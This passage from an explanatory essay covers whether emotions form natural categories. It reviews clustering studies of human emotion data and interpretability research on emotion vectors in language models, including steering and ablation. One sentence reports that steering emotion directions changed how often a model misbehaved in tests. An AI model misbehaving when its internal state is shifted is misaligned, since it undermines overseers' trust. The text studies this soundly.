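The third dataset came from Cowen and Keltner's *Self-report captures 27 distinct categories of emotion bridged by continuous gradients* (2017), in which 853 people watched selections from 2,185 short film clips. Some said yes or no to each of 34 emotion words, and others rated 14 general qualities of their experience, such as valence, arousal, effort and safety. Azari and colleagues labelled each clip with its most frequently chosen word and kept the nine labels that had enough clips, including awe, disgust, fear and nostalgia but not anger. A network given only the 14 ratings for each of the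 908 clips with these labels chose the right word 47.04% of the time, compared with 11.11% for guessing.

Clustering the same ratings produced three clusters. One of them mixed adoration, aesthetic appreciation, awe, nostalgia, romance and sexual desire, which is every category except anxiety, disgust and fear. Three clusters can't match nine categories one for one, but this cluster probably reflects how pleasant the clips were.

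Azari and colleagues offer two explanations for these results and don't choose between them. Emotion words may name stable biological categories that the clustering missed because the measurements were too sparse, noisy or heavily compressed. Stronger signals, such as those from the time of day or what a person ate for breakfast, might also have masked the emotional ones. Alternatively, the words may name varied populations of instances, as constructionists hold. A classifier could still beat chance in that case if researchers tend to pick stereotypical examples of each emotion. That reason can't apply to the heart data, though, because those examples came from the participants' own lives.

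### Categories without clusters

The film clips are a harder case than the other two datasets because two groups of researchers disagree about how much structure they contain. Cowen and Keltner found 27 varieties of experience in the yes-or-no answers. Azari and colleagues analysed the same answers with a method for discovering topics in documents and found no smaller number of groups that clearly fitted best. A conventional analysis of the same answers suggested five components.

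Cowen and Keltner's method looks for patterns of judgement that recur when different people rate the same clips. Barrett and several colleagues objected that it tends to confirm the categories the researchers started with. Cowen and Keltner replied in *Clarifying the Conceptualization, Dimensionality, and Structure of Emotion* (2018) that the method is unsupervised. It is, but the participants had answered with 34 words that the researchers supplied, so the concepts were already in the data.

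Cowen and Keltner's more important reply is that the 27 varieties are separate dimensions joined by gradients, not clusters. Similarly, temperature and humidity are different properties of the weather that people can measure reliably, but days don't fall into distinct groups of hot, cold, dry and humid. A clustering test that finds no groups is evidence against sharp boundaries, which Cowen and Keltner don't expect.

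A larger study from another laboratory, Han and Adolphs's *A shared structure for emotion experiences from narratives, videos, and everyday life* (2024), also found no sharp boundaries. Several hundred Americans rated the same film clips and a set of short narratives on 28 scales. An algorithm then sorted the clips into 30 groups and the narratives into 20, matching the number of intended emotions in each set. Agreement with the intended emotions was 0.244 for the narratives and 0.08 for the clips, on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random grouping would achieve. When the researchers clustered without fixing the number of groups, the data split first into pleasant and unpleasant experiences. Even among clear examples of the six basic emotions, the negative ones didn't separate well.

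Han and Adolphs concluded that about three dimensions are enough to describe experiences of the clips. Lin, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Structure of Emotion*, explain how the same clips could yield both 3 and 27 dimensions. Han and Adolphs kept the dimensions that accounted for most of the variation in the ratings, while Cowen and Keltner kept every dimension that raters reproduced reliably, however little variation it explained. If only a few clips make people nostalgic, nostalgia adds little to the total variation, but viewers may still agree on which clips those are. Lin and colleagues consider both approaches defensible. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* reports that at least 21 kinds of experience appeared in both English and Japanese ratings of these clips, so the small distinctions aren't just noise.

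### Actors and the scenes they played

Le Mau and colleagues, who include Barrett, compared the two approaches using faces. Their 604 photographs show professional actors playing detailed scenes, such as one in which a biker leaves a bar just as a Porsche backs into his motorcycle. About 40 people read each scene without seeing the photograph and rated how strongly it evoked each of 13 emotions. Trained coders recorded the action units in each face.

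The researchers grouped scenes that had similar emotion ratings. They tried every number of clusters from 1 to 604 and kept the solution in which the faces within a cluster were most alike. They measured the similarity of two faces as

*m* = 2 × (action units active in both faces) / (total active in one face + total active in the other)

If one face has four active units, the other has six and they share two, then *m* = 4/10 = 0.4.

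The best solution had 80 clusters and a median similarity of 0.4, which the researchers call moderate. Thirty-four clusters reached that level. Only one of these resembled an expression that basic emotion theory assigns to a single emotion, the raised brows and parted lips of fear. Another resembled a blend of fear and surprise. In one of the others, the actors smiled with raised cheeks in scenes that readers had associated with happiness, interest, pride or surprise.

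These clusters are weaker evidence for new categories than they might seem. Ten of the 12 most consistent ones contained only two to four photographs, and a few small groups of similar faces will turn up by luck when researchers choose the best of 604 solutions. The analysis also relied on emotion concepts, because the clustering used ratings on 13 emotion words. However, a similarity of 0.4 isn't as low as it looks, because two coders who examined the same photograph typically matched each other at only 0.71.

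To compare the faces with the labels, Le Mau and colleagues assigned each scene to its highest-rated emotion and checked whether the actor made the predicted face. The match was moderate for fear, happiness and surprise (0.44 to 0.50), and also for awe, which had only two scenes. It was weaker for the other nine emotions. Actors scowled in about 30% of the anger scenes. About half of all scowls came from anger scenes, which made up 21% of the set, so a scowl more than doubled the probability that the scene was about anger.

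Basic emotion theory predicts that the expected faces should appear more often when feelings are intense. When the researchers kept only the 444 most intense scenes, the faces were no closer to the predicted ones. They were also less specific, as the average share of predicted faces that came from scenes about other emotions rose from 58% to 77%. A defender of the theory could point out that the intense scenes also tended to evoke more emotions at once.

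Other participants rated the photographs, either alone or together with the scene. Their ratings of face and scene together had a median correlation of 0.84 with ratings of the scene alone and 0.66 with ratings of the face alone. The scene had more influence for every emotion except anger. The comparison somewhat favours the scene, because a written description can convey several feelings while a still photograph leaves out voice and movement. But if observers rely so much on the situation, a clustering of faces alone lacks much of what people use to recognise anger.

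### What the clustering could have missed

Small samples are a serious objection to the brain result. Azari and colleagues argued that 180 trials per person were enough because nobody had more than three clusters, but BIC penalises extra parameters, and each cluster needs several. Suppose a person's trials formed three equally spaced clusters, one for each emotion, that overlapped so much that even an ideal classifier would be right only 46% of the time. Going from one cluster to three would add at least ten parameters to the brain model, four for the coordinates of the new centres in two dimensions and six for the clusters' shares for the three emotions. To justify them, ln *L* would have to rise by 26. With this much overlap it would rise by only about 10, so BIC would favour a single cluster even though the categories were real.

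That could explain why eight people had one cluster, but not why the others had two or three. For those people, the method found something stronger than the emotion labels, but Azari and colleagues couldn't identify what it was.

The measurements were also limited. The heart study recorded skin conductance, but the researchers left it out because they couldn't reliably separate the signal from artefacts. Each film-clip rating was an average over nine viewers, which hides any differences between one person's fear and another's. Better data could reveal clusters that these analyses missed, or make their absence more convincing.

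Even perfect data wouldn't determine which things are similar, because similarity depends on which features count. The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved this in the 1960s with his ugly duckling theorem. Two swans and a duckling can form eight possible sets. If we treat each set as a property that its members share, any two birds share exactly two properties, one for the pair itself and one for the set of all three. So the duckling shares as many properties with each swan as the swans share with each other. With *n* objects, any two share 2<sup>*n*−2</sup> properties. The swans are more alike only if some properties, such as having a long neck, count for more than others.

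The choice of units can have the same effect as giving a feature more weight. Suppose a researcher records two measures in four episodes (the numbers are invented):

| Episode | Rise in heart rate (beats per minute) | Change in finger temperature (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Mild fear | 6 | −0.5 |
| Strong fear | 20 | −0.5 |
| Mild anger | 6 | +0.5 |
| Strong anger | 20 | +0.5 |

The researcher wants the two clusters that give the smallest total squared distance between the points and the centres of their clusters. If the clusters are fear and anger, each point is 7 units from its centre and the total is 4 × 7² = 196. If the clusters are mild and strong, each point is 0.5 units from its centre and the total is 4 × 0.5² = 1. The algorithm therefore groups the episodes by strength.

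If the researcher records temperature in hundredths of a degree, the total for mild and strong becomes 4 × 50² = 10,000, while the total for fear and anger is still 196. The algorithm now separates fear from anger. A common remedy is to rescale every feature to have the same variance, but here that turns the four points into the corners of a square, and the two groupings tie. A classifier trained with the labels gets every episode right in any units, because it only has to check whether the finger warmed or cooled.

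Changing the units doesn't affect a mixture model that estimates a separate spread for each feature, but the choice of features does. Azari and colleagues compressed the brain scans before clustering by keeping the patterns that varied most, so they could have discarded a small but consistent emotional signal.

### What success and failure show

A category that doesn't appear may still be real but not stand out in the chosen features at the available sample size. Suppose a sample has equal numbers of men and women, their heights each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 7 cm, and the averages are 14 cm apart. Guessing a person's sex from their height would be right 84% of the time. But the combined heights form a single hump, and an ordinary mixture model would usually need several hundred people before BIC favoured two clusters. Sex is still a biological category, and a researcher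 could find it easily by measuring something else.

Above-chance classification and successful probes show only that the measurements contain information about the labels. The labels may not mark a natural division. Suppose somebody labels everyone above 170 cm "tall" and everyone else "short". A classifier could predict these labels from shoe size far better than chance, although nothing in human biology changes at 170 cm.

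Success means more when the test examples differ substantially from the training examples. In *Cerebral topographies of perceived and felt emotions* (2025), Saarimäki, Nummenmaa and colleagues scanned 50 women as they watched film scenes, and other women rated the emotions in those scenes. A model fitted to some scenes then predicted the ratings of different scenes from brain activity, so the peculiarities of one film can't explain its success. Among the 46 emotions that raters reported reliably, the model beat chance for 54% of the emotions that viewers felt and 70% of those they saw in the characters.

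Saarimäki and colleagues also clustered the brain's responses to the named emotions. The clustering kept the labels, so it tested how the emotions relate to one another, not whether they would emerge from unlabelled scans. The viewers' ratings divided broadly into pleasant and unpleasant emotions, but the brain responses didn't. In the brain data, amusement ended up close to confusion, while fear-related emotions stayed together. This makes fear a better candidate than amusement for a category with its own pattern of brain activity.

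Similarly, if a language model's internal activity doesn't cluster by emotion, the model may still represent anger in a direction that accounts for little of the total variation. Topic and style probably account for far more.

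## Finding and testing emotion concepts inside language models

Researchers who look for such a direction usually start from text whose emotion they already know. The most detailed attempt is a study by the AI company Anthropic of one of its language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) derived a direction for each of 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". They then tested what these emotion vectors respond to and how changing the model's activity along them affects its behaviour.

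### Deriving an emotion vector

The researchers had Claude write 205,200 one-paragraph stories, each about a character who feels a particular emotion. It wrote 12 stories for each combination of an emotion word and one of 100 topics, such as an eviction notice or a neighbour's escaping dog. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms. In one anger story, the narrator sets down a coffee mug so hard that it shatters.

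The researchers then ran the stories through the same model and recorded its activity about two-thirds of the way through its layers, the successive stages of its processing. At each layer the model has a long list of numbers for every token (a word or part of a word). Three steps turn these lists into an emotion vector:

1. For each emotion *e*, average the activity over all its stories, leaving out the first 49 tokens of each, where the emotion may not be apparent yet. Call the result *m<sub>e</sub>*.
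2. Subtract the average over all 171 emotions: *u<sub>e</sub>* = *m<sub>e</sub>* − (*m*<sub>1</sub> + … + *m*<sub>171</sub>) / 171
3. Remove the part of *u<sub>e</sub>* that lies along the main directions in which emotionally neutral text varies: *v<sub>e</sub>* = *u<sub>e</sub>* − *PP*<sup>T</sup>*u<sub>e</sub>*

The columns of *P* are those directions, and the researchers used enough of them to account for half the variation in a set of neutral dialogues. If the activity had only two numbers, with *u<sub>e</sub>* = (3, 4), and neutral text varied only in the second number, the emotion vector *v<sub>e</sub>* would be (3, 0). A new text's score is how far its activity points along *v<sub>e</sub>*.

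The stories for each emotion cover the same 100 topics, so the second step removes most of the influence of the topics and of Claude's prose style. The third step is meant to remove other confounds, although Sofroniew and colleagues report that their main findings hold without it.

As with the sentiment neuron, the model was trained without emotion labels, but the search for emotion concepts used them. Each story's label is the emotion word in the instructions, so the method can't discover an emotion category that has no word on the list. Pretraining, in which the model learned to predict text, also provided labels of a kind, because people in the text often call one another angry, whereas a network trained only on photographs would have no such help.

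Claude had further training as an assistant after pretraining. When the researchers applied the same vectors to the model from before and after this training, the patterns of activity were similar, with a correlation of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally challenging ones. Most of what the vectors pick up therefore probably came from pretraining.

The method also means that the vectors capture how Claude writes about anger in short fiction, and Sofroniew and colleagues warn that such stories may favour stereotyped expressions. They found a separate representation for "deflected" emotion, as when a character stays outwardly calm where one would expect anger. The "angry" vector may therefore miss the anger of a man who is coldly polite for a week after losing a promotion, even if the model represents that anger elsewhere.

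### What the vectors respond to

In a large collection of ordinary documents, the passages that most strongly activated each emotion vector matched that emotion. The researchers also wrote twelve messages that imply an emotion without naming it. A message from a user whose dog had died that morning increased the activation of the "sad" vector, and one from a user whose colleague had won a promotion by taking credit for the user's work increased that of the "angry" vector.

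A more demanding test changed a number in a message and kept the wording almost constant. In one message, a user says they feel great and have no pain after taking Tylenol, and asks for help getting more Tylenol. The "terrified" vector activated more strongly in the model's later layers when the dose was 8,000 milligrams instead of 1,000. The message contains no fearful vocabulary that could explain the difference.

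Nobody in the overdose message is terrified, so the "terrified" vector seems to have responded to the frightening situation or to the alarmed reply the model was about to write. English speakers distinguish "frightened" from "frightening", but stories about frightened people in frightening situations don't show which of the two a vector represents. The overdose message separates them, and on this evidence the vector covers more than a person's terror.

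Activity along the vectors at the last token before the reply predicted the reply's emotional tone with a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for activity at the end of the user's message. All twelve implied-emotion messages raised activity along the "loving" vector, including the one about the stolen credit. This makes more sense as preparation for a kind reply than as a reading of the user's emotions.

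Activity along the vectors can also reflect which person feels which emotion. In 16 texts, two people each felt a different emotion. When the text mentioned one of them again, activity in the later layers rose along the vector for that person's emotion and stayed low along the vector for the other's. The later layers also reflected negation. When a user wrote that they did *not* feel an emotion, there was little activity along its vector in those layers.

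Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the derivation on the pretrained-only version of Gemma 2 27B, an open-weights Google model. He then found the token in 47,274 ordinary documents where each vector responded most. For 90 of the 171 vectors, it was a numeral, a punctuation mark, a blank space or a function word. Random directions peaked on such tokens even more often. Among the top documents, 148 contained the emotion word itself, but the peak fell on that word in only 9. The surrounding passages mostly fit the emotion, so the vectors are better at identifying emotional passages than at locating the emotion within them.

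Hollowell's results also suggest that the 171 vectors represent fewer than 171 separate concepts. Eight of the ten vectors in the joy family peaked on the same digit, which is part of a tag that replaces people's names in a set of anonymised chats. Sixteen fear vectors shared so many of their top passages that he describes them as acting like a single detector of racing hearts. People may not distinguish "scared" from "frightened" either, but an evaluator shouldn't claim finer distinctions than the vectors show.

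He had less success with the twelve implied-emotion messages. Under his first scoring rule, the expected vector ranked first for none of them. When he corrected for each vector's usual level of activity, the expected vector ranked in the top 15 for all twelve. He treats this as a clue rather than a finding because he changed the rule after the first one failed.

### Comparing the vectors with human ratings

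Sofroniew and colleagues next compared the vectors with one another. "Fear" and "anxiety" point in similar directions, as do "sadness" and "grief", while "joy" and "sadness" point in partly opposite ones. The researchers also used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the 171 vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. The first direction accounted for about a quarter of the variation and the second for about a seventh.

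They compared these components with ratings of emotion words that James Russell and Albert Mehrabian published in 1977. Across the 45 words that the two lists share, the first component correlated with people's ratings of valence at 0.81, and the second correlated with their ratings of arousal at 0.66.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because anger and fear are both unpleasant and high in arousal, so a model could match people's ratings of valence and arousal without distinguishing the two. The 1977 ratings also covered dominance, which might separate them, but neither Sofroniew and colleagues nor Hollowell compared it with the vectors. The groupings are more informative. When Sofroniew and colleagues sorted Claude's vectors into ten clusters, anger fell with hostility and frustration. In Gemma 2, on average 95% of the ten nearest neighbours of a core anger word belonged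 to the anger cluster, and the equivalent figure for fear was about 89%.

Sofroniew and colleagues treat the comparison with human ratings as a sanity check. They don't find the match particularly surprising, because they think a simple embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers, might show similar structure if given the stories or even just the emotion words.

Hollowell tested a version of this idea on Gemma. Before its first layer runs, the model looks up a fixed list of numbers for each token, regardless of the surrounding text. He used the same kind of stories to build emotion vectors from these lists alone. The vectors for "afraid" and "scared" were already nearly identical (a cosine similarity of 0.96). The first component had a correlation of 0.48 with valence, but the correlation for arousal was only 0.18. In the later layers the correlations were 0.72 and 0.67. So the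 remark is about half right for valence and mostly wrong for arousal, which this network has to compute from context.

Even a perfect match with the human ratings would be evidence only about how people use emotion words, because the raters judged those words and the model learned from text that contains them.

### How well the structure replicates

The replications in open models agree on valence but not on arousal. Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new stories and otherwise followed the published procedure as closely as he could. Van der Ben and colleagues had two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each write nine stories per emotion, then ran each model on both sets of stories.

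| Model that read the stories | Model that wrote them | Valence (first component) | Arousal (second component) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B, pretraining only | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus-8B | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Apertus-8B | Apertus-8B | 0.72 | 0.17 |

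The rows are only roughly comparable. Van der Ben and colleagues used a different set of human ratings and reported the best layer for each figure, which tends to raise the correlations. Hollowell's valence figure is based on only 45 words and has a 95% confidence interval from 0.54 to 0.85, so it is statistically compatible with Claude's.

The valence result seems robust, since it appears in models from three developers and with stories from three writers. For arousal, the choice of writer mattered more than that of reader. Replacing Apertus's stories with Gemma's roughly doubled the correlation with arousal in Gemma-4-E4B and raised it even more in Apertus-8B. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity, but they haven't checked this.

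Hollowell's arousal figure of 0.67 is almost the same as Claude's, but he doesn't count arousal as replicated because the result depends on the word list and the layer. When he used random subsets of 27 emotions, arousal moved off the second component about two-thirds of the time, and the median correlation fell to 0.43. This may explain why Lihao Sun and colleagues, who used 27 emotions, found no single component for arousal in three other models.

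This is the same rotation problem that affects mood questionnaires. Principal component analysis sets its axes by how much the vectors vary along them, and in Gemma 2 the second and third components account for similar shares of the variance, 13.4% and 11.6%. A modest change to the word list can therefore rotate one into the other. The two components together still carry information about arousal, with a correlation of 0.75. But whether an evaluator finds an arousal axis in a model depends partly on which words were on the list.

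The models also differ in where the first component aligns with valence. In Apertus-8B, it was almost unrelated to valence in the first half of the network, then aligned with it quite abruptly. In Gemma-4-E4B, the alignment came early, and on one set of stories it nearly vanished before the middle of the network, although the overall arrangement of the vectors changed little. A monitor designed for one model's layers might therefore measure something other than valence in another's.

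### What word associations can already do

A story written without the word "desperate" can still mention arrests, unpaid rent or begging, which often appear near that word in other text. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) asked how much a program could achieve with such associations alone. He used static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed list of numbers computed from the words it tends to occur with. He represented each story by the average of its words' lists, so no network processed the story and word order made no difference.

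Anthropic hadn't released its stories, so Barenholtz used 709 stories about twelve emotions that a replication project had generated with another model, Qwen2.5-7B, under the same ban. He derived emotion directions from stories on three-quarters of the topics and tested them on the rest. He measured success by AUC, the probability that a random story about an emotion scores higher for that emotion than a random story about another one (0.5 is chance).

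The static embeddings scored 0.84 to 0.88, depending on which of three published sets he used. Their top choice among twelve emotions was correct for 41% to 51% of the stories, compared with 11% for always choosing the most common emotion. Directions that he built from the emotion words alone, without any stories, still scored 0.75 to 0.80. He found a similar result for Reddit comments that people had labelled with 27 emotions, where removing every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym lowered the AUC by only about 0.01.

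Static embeddings can classify stories by emotion even when the stories never name it, including stories on new topics. So when a language model's vectors pass the same test, that doesn't establish that the model represents something more abstract than vocabulary.

Claude's vectors may still capture more than word associations. Barenholtz had no language-model scores for the same twelve-emotion stories, so we don't know how much better, if at all, language models would do than static embeddings. In his parallel test on sentences describing pain, static embeddings separated pain from the matched controls with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.88, while 25 language models scored between 0.91 and 1.00. The static embeddings also had trouble separating pain from intensely positive experiences (0.66 to 0.71), but all the language models could do it.

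Averaging words also has limits that better word embeddings wouldn't remove. "Anna is calm but Ben is furious" and "Ben is calm but Anna is furious" contain the same words, so they have the same average, and no direction can show who is angry. Changing the dose in the Tylenol message changes one item in the average. Claude's results on sentences about two people and on the overdose are therefore better evidence of a concept than its results on the stories, despite coming from far fewer examples. Barenholtz himself says that evidence about the model itself is most likely to come from the graded messages and from steering.

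Human concepts include associations too. Someone who didn't connect grief with funerals would hardly have the concept of grief. The baseline shows which part of the concept is easy to learn from text, so an evaluator should test whether the model has the rest.

### Changing the model's activity

A vector could match human usage and still play no part in what the model does. To find out, Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model, which means adding a vector to its activity while it works:

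*h′* = *h* + *s* × *r* × *v<sub>e</sub>* / |*v<sub>e</sub>*|

Here *h* is the original activity at a token, *r* is the average length of the activity at that layer, and *s* is the steering strength.

The researchers first measured the model's preferences without steering. They had it choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, and used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, the rating used in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374 and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to score higher (*r* = 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector more strongly tended to score lower (*r* = −0.74).

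They then steered on the words describing half of the activities, with *s* = 0.5, and did not steer on the rest. "Blissful" raised the steered activities by 212 Elo points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, the model would choose a steered activity over a previously equal rival about 77% of the time after "blissful" steering and about 15% of the time after "hostile" steering. Across 35 emotion vectors, the effect of steering correlated with how well the vector had predicted preferences beforehand (*r* = 0.85).

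This last figure is the most convincing of the set. Steering a network hard in any direction might disturb it, but disturbance alone wouldn't raise preferences with some vectors and lower them with others in the predicted order. However, the vectors differ most in valence, so a single feature for "good" or "bad" could produce much of the pattern, with nothing specific to bliss or hostility. Steering on the description of an activity might also change how the model interprets the description, as though it were written more warmly, rather than how it evaluates the activity.

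Steering also changed how often the model misbehaved in tests. Valence alone can't explain all of those effects, because steering towards "happy" and steering towards "sad" both reduced one kind of misbehaviour.

The interpretation of such results depends on the strength of the added vector. At *s* = 0.5, the vector is half as long as the model's typical activity, which may be far outside anything that occurs naturally. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) caps the strength at a level where the model still writes coherent text. It also samples random directions, which show the effect of a vector of the same size with no particular meaning.

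### Removing the emotion directions

Steering shows that a model can respond to a direction, but not that the model ordinarily relies on it. Ablation tests this reliance by removing the direction and checking whether performance falls.

In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026) used labelled Reddit comments to derive directions for eight emotions in two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-3B. They then tested whether the models depend on these directions to classify text as positive or negative. Removing the seven-dimensional space that the directions span lowered accuracy on a set of tweets by more than nine percentage points in both models, while removing seven random dimensions lowered it by less than one.

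But this comparison is unfair to the random directions. A model's activity isn't spread evenly over its dimensions, and the emotion space contained much more of it. In the larger model, removing the emotion space took out 8.1% of the activity's squared length, which the researchers call its energy, while removing a random space took out 0.35%. Khan and colleagues therefore removed only a fraction β of the emotion component, and chose β for each text so that the change had the same energy as removing a random space:

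*h′* = *h* − β*QQ*<sup>T</sup>*h*

Here *QQ*<sup>T</sup>*h* is the part of the activity that lies in the emotion space.

When the removals were matched for energy, removing emotion lowered accuracy on the tweets by 1.1 to 2.4 percentage points more than removing random directions did, from a starting accuracy of about 87%. All four differences (two models, with and without the neutral-text correction) remained statistically significant after correction for eight comparisons. On sentences from film reviews, the extra drop was 0.15 to 0.66 points, and none of the four effects remained significant after the correction for multiple comparisons. Khan and colleagues treat both analyses as exploratory, and under a stricter method for the tweets, only the smaller model's effects were clearly above zero.

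These effects are small, but matching the energy also weakens the test. The energy of the change is proportional to β², so reducing it from 8.1% to 0.35% means removing only about a fifth of the emotion component (√(0.35/8.1) ≈ 0.21). For the smaller model, the fraction is about two-fifths. A model that relied heavily on emotion might still perform well with the remainder. The true importance of the emotion directions probably lies between the results of the full and matched removals, since full removal overstates it and matched removal may understate it.

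Neither version shows that the models use emotion rather than plain sentiment, because removing the emotion space also removes much of the sentiment. Between 41% and 67% of the direction that best separates positive from negative text lay inside the emotion space (again measured by squared length). A better control would remove a space that varies just as much with ordinary text but overlaps less with sentiment.

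Khan and colleagues also steered the models along a valence direction, made by subtracting the average of the four negative emotions from the average of the four positive ones. This direction changed the models' answers more than any of 50 random directions did, but only with the neutral-text correction. That correction made little difference in Claude. It may have mattered more here because a single component accounted for more than 99% of the variation in these models' activity on neutral text.

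None of this contradicts the results for Claude, which is a much larger model and had a different task. Nobody has yet applied the matched test to Claude's preferences.

### Guilt, sadness and who is to blame

To test for more than valence, an experiment needs two emotions that feel equally bad but differ in some other way that a theory can predict. Appraisal theory supplies such pairs. For example, sadness and guilt can follow the same loss but differ in whether the person is responsible for it. The owner of a treasured vase will probably be sad if it gets broken, but is likely to feel guilty if they broke it themselves.

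Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, tested whether models use this distinction. They used 6,800 short descriptions of events, each with a self-reported emotion, chosen from 13, and ratings of 23 appraisals, such as how pleasant and how sudden the event was and who was responsible. These labels suit this purpose better than a stranger's guess about the person's feelings.

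The researchers first looked for where ten open models work out the emotion in a description. They copied activity from the model's processing of one description into its processing of another and checked whether the answer changed to match the first description. Copying the full activity from early layers had no effect. Copying it from late layers nearly always worked, which is expected once the model has settled on an answer. Copying the output of individual components was more informative, because it worked only in a narrow band around the middle layers. In the smallest model, attention had just shifted to emotionally important words at that point. The components in this band weren't critical in a control task about syntax.

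Tak and colleagues then altered the appraisals by strengthening or weakening directions they found in Llama 3.2 1B for qualities such as pleasantness and the person's own responsibility. Strengthening the responsibility direction shifted the model's answer from sadness to guilt, as appraisal theory predicts. This is more specific evidence about a concept's role than a shift from "bad" to "good", because it shows that the model connects guilt with the right kind of reason.

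Tak and colleagues analysed only descriptions for which the model's answer agreed with the human label. That is sensible for studying how a model reaches correct answers, but it leaves out the disagreements, which would show an evaluator where the model's concept of guilt differs from people's. They also made the appraisal changes in only one small model.

### Having the concept of fear and being afraid

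Most of the evidence about emotion vectors concerns a model's concepts of emotions, not whether it feels them. A doctor needs the concept of fear to recognise a panic attack, but she doesn't need to be afraid. The same fear vector activates when a user is frightened, when a character in a story is frightened and when the assistant's own reply expresses alarm.

Sofroniew and colleagues looked for emotion vectors specific to the assistant. They had a model write dialogues between a human and an AI, with each speaker's emotion chosen separately. They found that Claude has one set of directions for the emotions of whoever is speaking and another, nearly at right angles to the first, for those of the other speaker. Neither set was specific to the assistant, and replacing the human and the AI with "Person 1" and "Person 2" gave almost the same directions. People, by contrast, experience their own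 emotions from a single point of view and represent them differently from a stranger's. The researchers add that their method could have missed vectors specific to the assistant.

The vectors are also local, in that they track the emotion that matters at each point in the text, mainly for predicting what comes next. Someone who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but the activation of Claude's "sad" vector can drop. Some context carries over, though. In one test, a user described an anniversary party in identical words after saying either that their marriage had been going really well or that it had been really hard lately. In the later layers, the "happy" vector's activation differed between the two versions during the description, and the difference was also pronounced just before the reply, where it was relevant to the response.

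The researchers also searched directly for a lasting state. They generated dialogues in which a character had one of 15 emotions and expressed it, hid it or discussed a neutral topic without expressing it. They then trained a classifier to identify the emotion from the model's activity while the character spoke. On dialogues it hadn't seen, the classifier was right 71% of the time for expressed emotions, 76% for hidden ones and 39% for neutral topics. Guessing would be right about 7% of the time.

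The researchers then ran the classifier on ordinary documents. Even the strongest responses were very weak, and the passages that produced them had little recognisable emotional content. The researchers concluded that the classifier had probably learned peculiarities of the generated dialogues, and they didn't claim to have found a lasting state. Testing on held-out examples from the same source would not have revealed the problem.

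The failed search is only modest evidence that no such state exists. The model might represent the state in a form that a simple classifier can't read. It also might not need to keep the state active, because attention gives it access to its representations of earlier tokens whenever it produces a new one. It could recover the fact that the assistant is worried each time the fact becomes relevant. Human brains have to keep some activity going between those moments, so Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that persistence may be the wrong standard for these models.

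The comparison with the doctor is also imperfect, because her concept of panic doesn't normally make her panic, while Claude's emotion vectors influence what the assistant says and does. Sofroniew and colleagues call this "functional emotions", meaning patterns of expression and behaviour that resemble those of a person with the emotion and that depend on the model's emotion concepts. An actor who uses an understanding of fear to play a frightened character may be a closer comparison, although the actor has a body that can become frightened too, and Claude has no heart rate or hormones. If an emotion is a particular bodily state, or a concept applied to bodily states, the vectors can supply at most the concept.

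This distinction affects how to interpret reports of a model's mood. After Claude was trained as an assistant, its activity just before replies increased along the "brooding" and "gloomy" directions and decreased along "playful" and "enthusiastic". Activity at that point predicts the tone of the coming reply, and the trained model does respond more soberly to flattery and invitations to agree. The measurements therefore support a claim about the model's replies, but a claim about its feelings, such as that training made it sad, would need a different kind of evidence.

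Sofroniew and colleagues take no position on whether language models experience anything, and their results would be the same either way. Barenholtz similarly doesn't take the ability to read an emotion from a model's activity as evidence that the model is in that emotional state, or the finding that word associations also capture much of the information about emotion as evidence that it has no such states.

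## Testing agreement across methods, cultures and unfamiliar cases

An evaluator can compare an anger probe with people's own reports and with observers' judgements, but none of these is a perfect measure of anger. Psychologists usually have the same problem. The social scientist Donald Campbell wrote that they have "only other invalid measures" to check a test against. *William Wimsatt, Donald Campbell, and the Idea of Robustness* (Thompson, 2026) describes Campbell's answer, which was to use several measures that go wrong for different reasons, such as self-reports and skin conductance.

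### Two emotions and three methods

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) treats every test score as a mixture of a trait and a method. A score on an anger questionnaire reflects both anger and habits such as choosing high numbers on every scale. Researchers can't separate these two influences with only one trait and one method, so Campbell and Fiske ask them to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and examine all the correlations together.

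Suppose 200 people talk about a bad day. They rate their own anger and fear, observers rate both emotions from a video, and a researcher runs the transcripts through a language model and reads off an anger probe and a fear probe. The six scores give fifteen correlations (the numbers are invented):

| | Reported anger | Reported fear | Observed anger | Observed fear | Anger probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
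| Reported fear | 0.30 | | | | |
| Observed anger | 0.49 | 0.15 | | | |
| Observed fear | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.30 | | |
| Anger probe | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | |
| Fear probe | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.70 |

Campbell and Fiske set four requirements:

1. Different measures of the same trait should correlate well above zero.
2. They should correlate more strongly than measures that share neither trait nor method.
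3. They should also correlate more strongly than measures of different traits by the same method.
4. The traits should be related to one another in the same pattern whichever methods the researcher uses.

Self-reports and observers meet the first three. Their two measures of anger correlate at 0.49, compared with 0.15 when both the emotion and the method differ and 0.30 when only the emotion does. (The fourth needs at least three traits to be informative, because two traits have only one relationship.)

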